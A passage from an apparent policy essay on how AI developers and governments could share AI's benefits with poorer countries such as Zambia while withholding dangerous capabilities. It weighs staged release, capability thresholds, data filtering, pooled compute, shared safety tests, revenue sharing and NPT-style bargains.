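*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long attackers and defenders would each wait for an equivalent when a company withholds an AI model. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the withheld model, imitate it or find a foreign substitute, while a district hospital often can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, such attackers get an equivalent after 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so withholding delays the defenders more. But amateurs with no other route to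 the model would gain almost the full benefit of a release, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is generally better.

A head start works only if defenders finish preparing before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the probability is:

P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. With Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95 and a six-month head start, a bank that needs three months on average (μ = 4) has a 74% chance of being ready in time, and a hospital that needs a year (μ = 1) has a 32% chance. If the company never published the weights, the hospital's chance would rise only to 51%. Halving the hospital's preparation time would help about as much without making anyone wait longer for the weights.

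A head start is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons. Engineers can fix a software flaw in days, but a country can't prepare vaccines in six months against viruses that nobody has made yet.

The developer also decides who counts as a defender. When Anthropic first limited Mythos to selected American organisations, Germany's central bank called for European access, as ORF Middle East reported. Access later widened, but a ministry in Lusaka couldn't count on being invited or plan around the eventual release of the weights. Thinking Machines says the steps may stop short of publication, and it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one step to the next.

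### Open release below a capability threshold

Developers could publish models that test below an agreed level of danger and keep stronger ones on their own servers. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers like these, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. The ministry could keep, adapt and run a published model in Zambia without sending records abroad.

The threshold is hard to set. Thinking Machines retrained Inkling to comply with harmful requests, compared it with models people could already download, and found no material added risk. A fixed limit would be stricter, but in biology it may come too late. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models on the test, some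 open, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A limit low enough to exclude such models would cover model files that people already have.

Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, might work better than limiting general ability. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as the reagents and conditions a procedure needs, which a model can't easily work out. A developer who left these out of the training data could publish a model that recognises measles and interprets blood tests but gives little help with growing viruses. The company regards the effectiveness of such filtering as an open question, since a model that reasons well enough might reconstruct what it never read. Filtering would also make the model less useful to the national laboratory, whose virologists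 need some of the missing information.

The ministry could therefore split the work. Clinics would run a filtered open model on machines in Zambia, while a few named virologists would use a stronger hosted one. If the provider withdrew, the laboratory would lose its best tool, but nurses could still use the open model. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends a similar mix for middle powers, with domestic models below the frontier and several deals to import the best ones.

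Tse and colleagues expect that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them will take over checking identities and monitoring use. Those checks wouldn't cover a copy that one person gives another on a disk.

### Pooled computing power and funds

In a shorter article with the same title as the 2025 report, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that governments or companies could share computing power, much as countries share the machines at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. A few hours a day on a shared cluster would let Zambia's ministry train a model on local data, but would be much less useful to clinics, which see patients all day.

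The pool's managers would decide who gets time and for what. They could classify the jobs people submit to check that nobody is training a dangerous model, a technique Dennis and colleagues describe for cloud companies. But chips are of little use without data, engineers and reliable electricity. Dennis and colleagues also cite research suggesting that sharing AI technology could intensify a race, because a country that had been too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance.

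Funding a pool is also a problem. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, and the UN's proposed AI fund has no confirmed pledges. Nobody appears to be running an international pool big enough to give developing countries regular use of frontier models.

Middle-sized economies have a stronger reason to pay, because a joint project could make them more independent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that they must now either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind without it, but that they could challenge this by pooling their resources. Zambia would probably be a customer of such a project rather than a member, but a third supplier would give it another option if Washington or Beijing cut it off.

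### Shared safety tests and tools

Sharing test results conflicts least with holding back dangerous capabilities, because publishing a result doesn't usually make anyone's model more capable. The World Internet Conference report notes that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are mostly rich countries, is running joint tests of frontier models. If those institutes also tested medical advice and published the results, Zambia could learn which models recommend dangerous drug doses before buying one.

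Developers can also share tools such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that sorts material according to a written policy. The ministry could use it to screen questions to its own medical model and block those about making viruses more infectious. The filter would protect only the ministry's copy of the medical model, and only while staff left it on.

Rivals already share some safety information in other fields. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that help satellites avoid collisions. But sharing safety information would not provide medical care, so the ministry would need one of the other proposals too.

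### Sharing applications or revenue

A donor could instead give Zambia a finished application, such as a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Such a narrow tool can be very useful without answering questions about viruses. Donors could encourage companies to build one by making an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody develops it. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. The ministry's main risk is that the donor will lose interest and the money for maintenance will run out.

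Money is more flexible, since Zambia could spend it on nurses if they would save more lives than software. Under the "Windfall Clause", a 2019 proposal, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of their profits above a very high threshold. Signing costs little at first, so companies may readily agree, but they would have a strong reason to back out if the profits arrive. OpenAI began with a related arrangement, in which investors' returns above a cap would go to a nonprofit, but was reportedly planning to abandon it to attract investment. An "AI Growth Bond" would not rely on such promises. A public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so its income would tend to grow with the industry.

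*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a moral argument that fits these proposals well. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which it distinguishes from a right to help govern it. One of its examples is a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations, while women and babies died. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt for free. But sharing forceps or seat belts doesn't help anyone start a pandemic, as sharing an AI model might. If the claim is to benefit from the technology, giving people a good diagnostic tool might satisfy it without giving them the model behind it.

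Sharing AI's benefits while holding back dangerous capabilities would not satisfy a government that wants to develop AI itself. An AI application can improve health care in Zambia, and cash may too, but neither gives Zambians much influence over what the next models can do or whose languages they support.

### The nuclear bargain

Some proposals call for an agreement that gives countries access to AI's benefits in return for accepting limits. The usual model is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which now has 191 parties. Parties that had not exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise never to acquire one, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires other parties to help them if they can. In Article VI, all parties, including those with nuclear weapons,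 promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

Article IV is weaker than it sounds because it specifies no amount of money or technology. Article V is less famous but more closely resembles hosted access. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, but a device built for digging could also be used as a bomb. Article V therefore promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of the explosions but not the devices, at a price that excluded research costs. Interest in such explosions faded, and the promise went unused.

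AI versions of the bargain differ mainly in what they offer. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested giving countries access to a joint project's safe technology if they joined a system of rules. Under "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and together withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The benefits can be very vague. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have countries "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing AI's benefits, an even weaker commitment than Article IV's.

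The nuclear bargain has often seemed unfair to countries without weapons, because the promised disarmament has not happened. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the parties' conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, while Iran accused the nuclear powers of violating their duty to disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. An AI treaty that let today's leaders continue while everyone else stopped would invite the same complaint. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it saw the plan as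 an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Countries have also used peaceful nuclear technology in weapons programmes. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that even training a country's scientists or supplying it with research reactors made it more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Fuhrmann added in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that the effect was particularly strong when the recipient later faced an international crisis. India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 nuclear test, though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

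Other scholars disagree about how much civilian nuclear help contributes to weapons programmes. In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) takes the opposite view in its title. Countries that already want a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. A civilian programme also brings inspectors and foreign fuel suppliers, who make a secret weapons project riskier.

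The nuclear analogy is weakest on inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and power stations normally use fuel far below weapons grade. But when someone copies a model file, nothing goes missing, and the same file can help a nurse treat a virus or a criminal spread one. Reactors also need new fuel, so a supplier keeps some influence, while downloaded weights work indefinitely. Hatz argues that such differences can be instructive because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Hosted access and chips are closer to the nuclear case, because a provider can stop a service and inspectors can count chips, which eventually need replacing.

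### Assurance for both sides

Nuclear diplomats have tried to reassure countries that they can get fuel, while keeping control over how those countries use it. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country can ask for some if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't buy fuel elsewhere. It must have accepted IAEA inspections and be complying with them, but it can keep the right to make its own fuel. The Arms Control Association (2015) explains that the promise is credible only if the country that originally supplied the uranium can't veto a delivery.

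Nobody had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium reserve since it opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may be because the market has worked well or because the reserve discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off.

An AI reserve could work similarly. An international body would keep a strong model and enough chips to run it, and serve countries whose usual provider had cut them off for reasons outside the agreed criteria. It would record and limit dangerous uses, as a company can. But unlike uranium, which keeps for years, a frontier model can fall behind in months, so companies would have to keep handing over new weights and trust the body to protect them. Washington and Beijing would also have to give up their vetoes in advance, which seems unlikely after their actions in 2026.

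A more modest reserve could run the best open model without any company having to share its secrets. The model would be a few months behind the frontier but good enough for most clinics. It wouldn't replace the hosted virology help that Zambia's laboratory had lost, and the chips would still have to be in a country that couldn't shut them down at will.

Suppliers need assurance too, and they can get it more easily by hosting a model than by handing over its weights. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice. A country that left an AI agreement would keep any weights it had received, but a provider could end its access to a hosted model.

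For the laboratory, Zambia could let an independent auditor review the virologists' questions while keeping patient records from the provider. In return, the provider and its government could promise notice, reasons and an appeal before cutting off access, except in an emergency. That exception would need a narrow definition and a time limit, or it could be used to justify another sudden cutoff.
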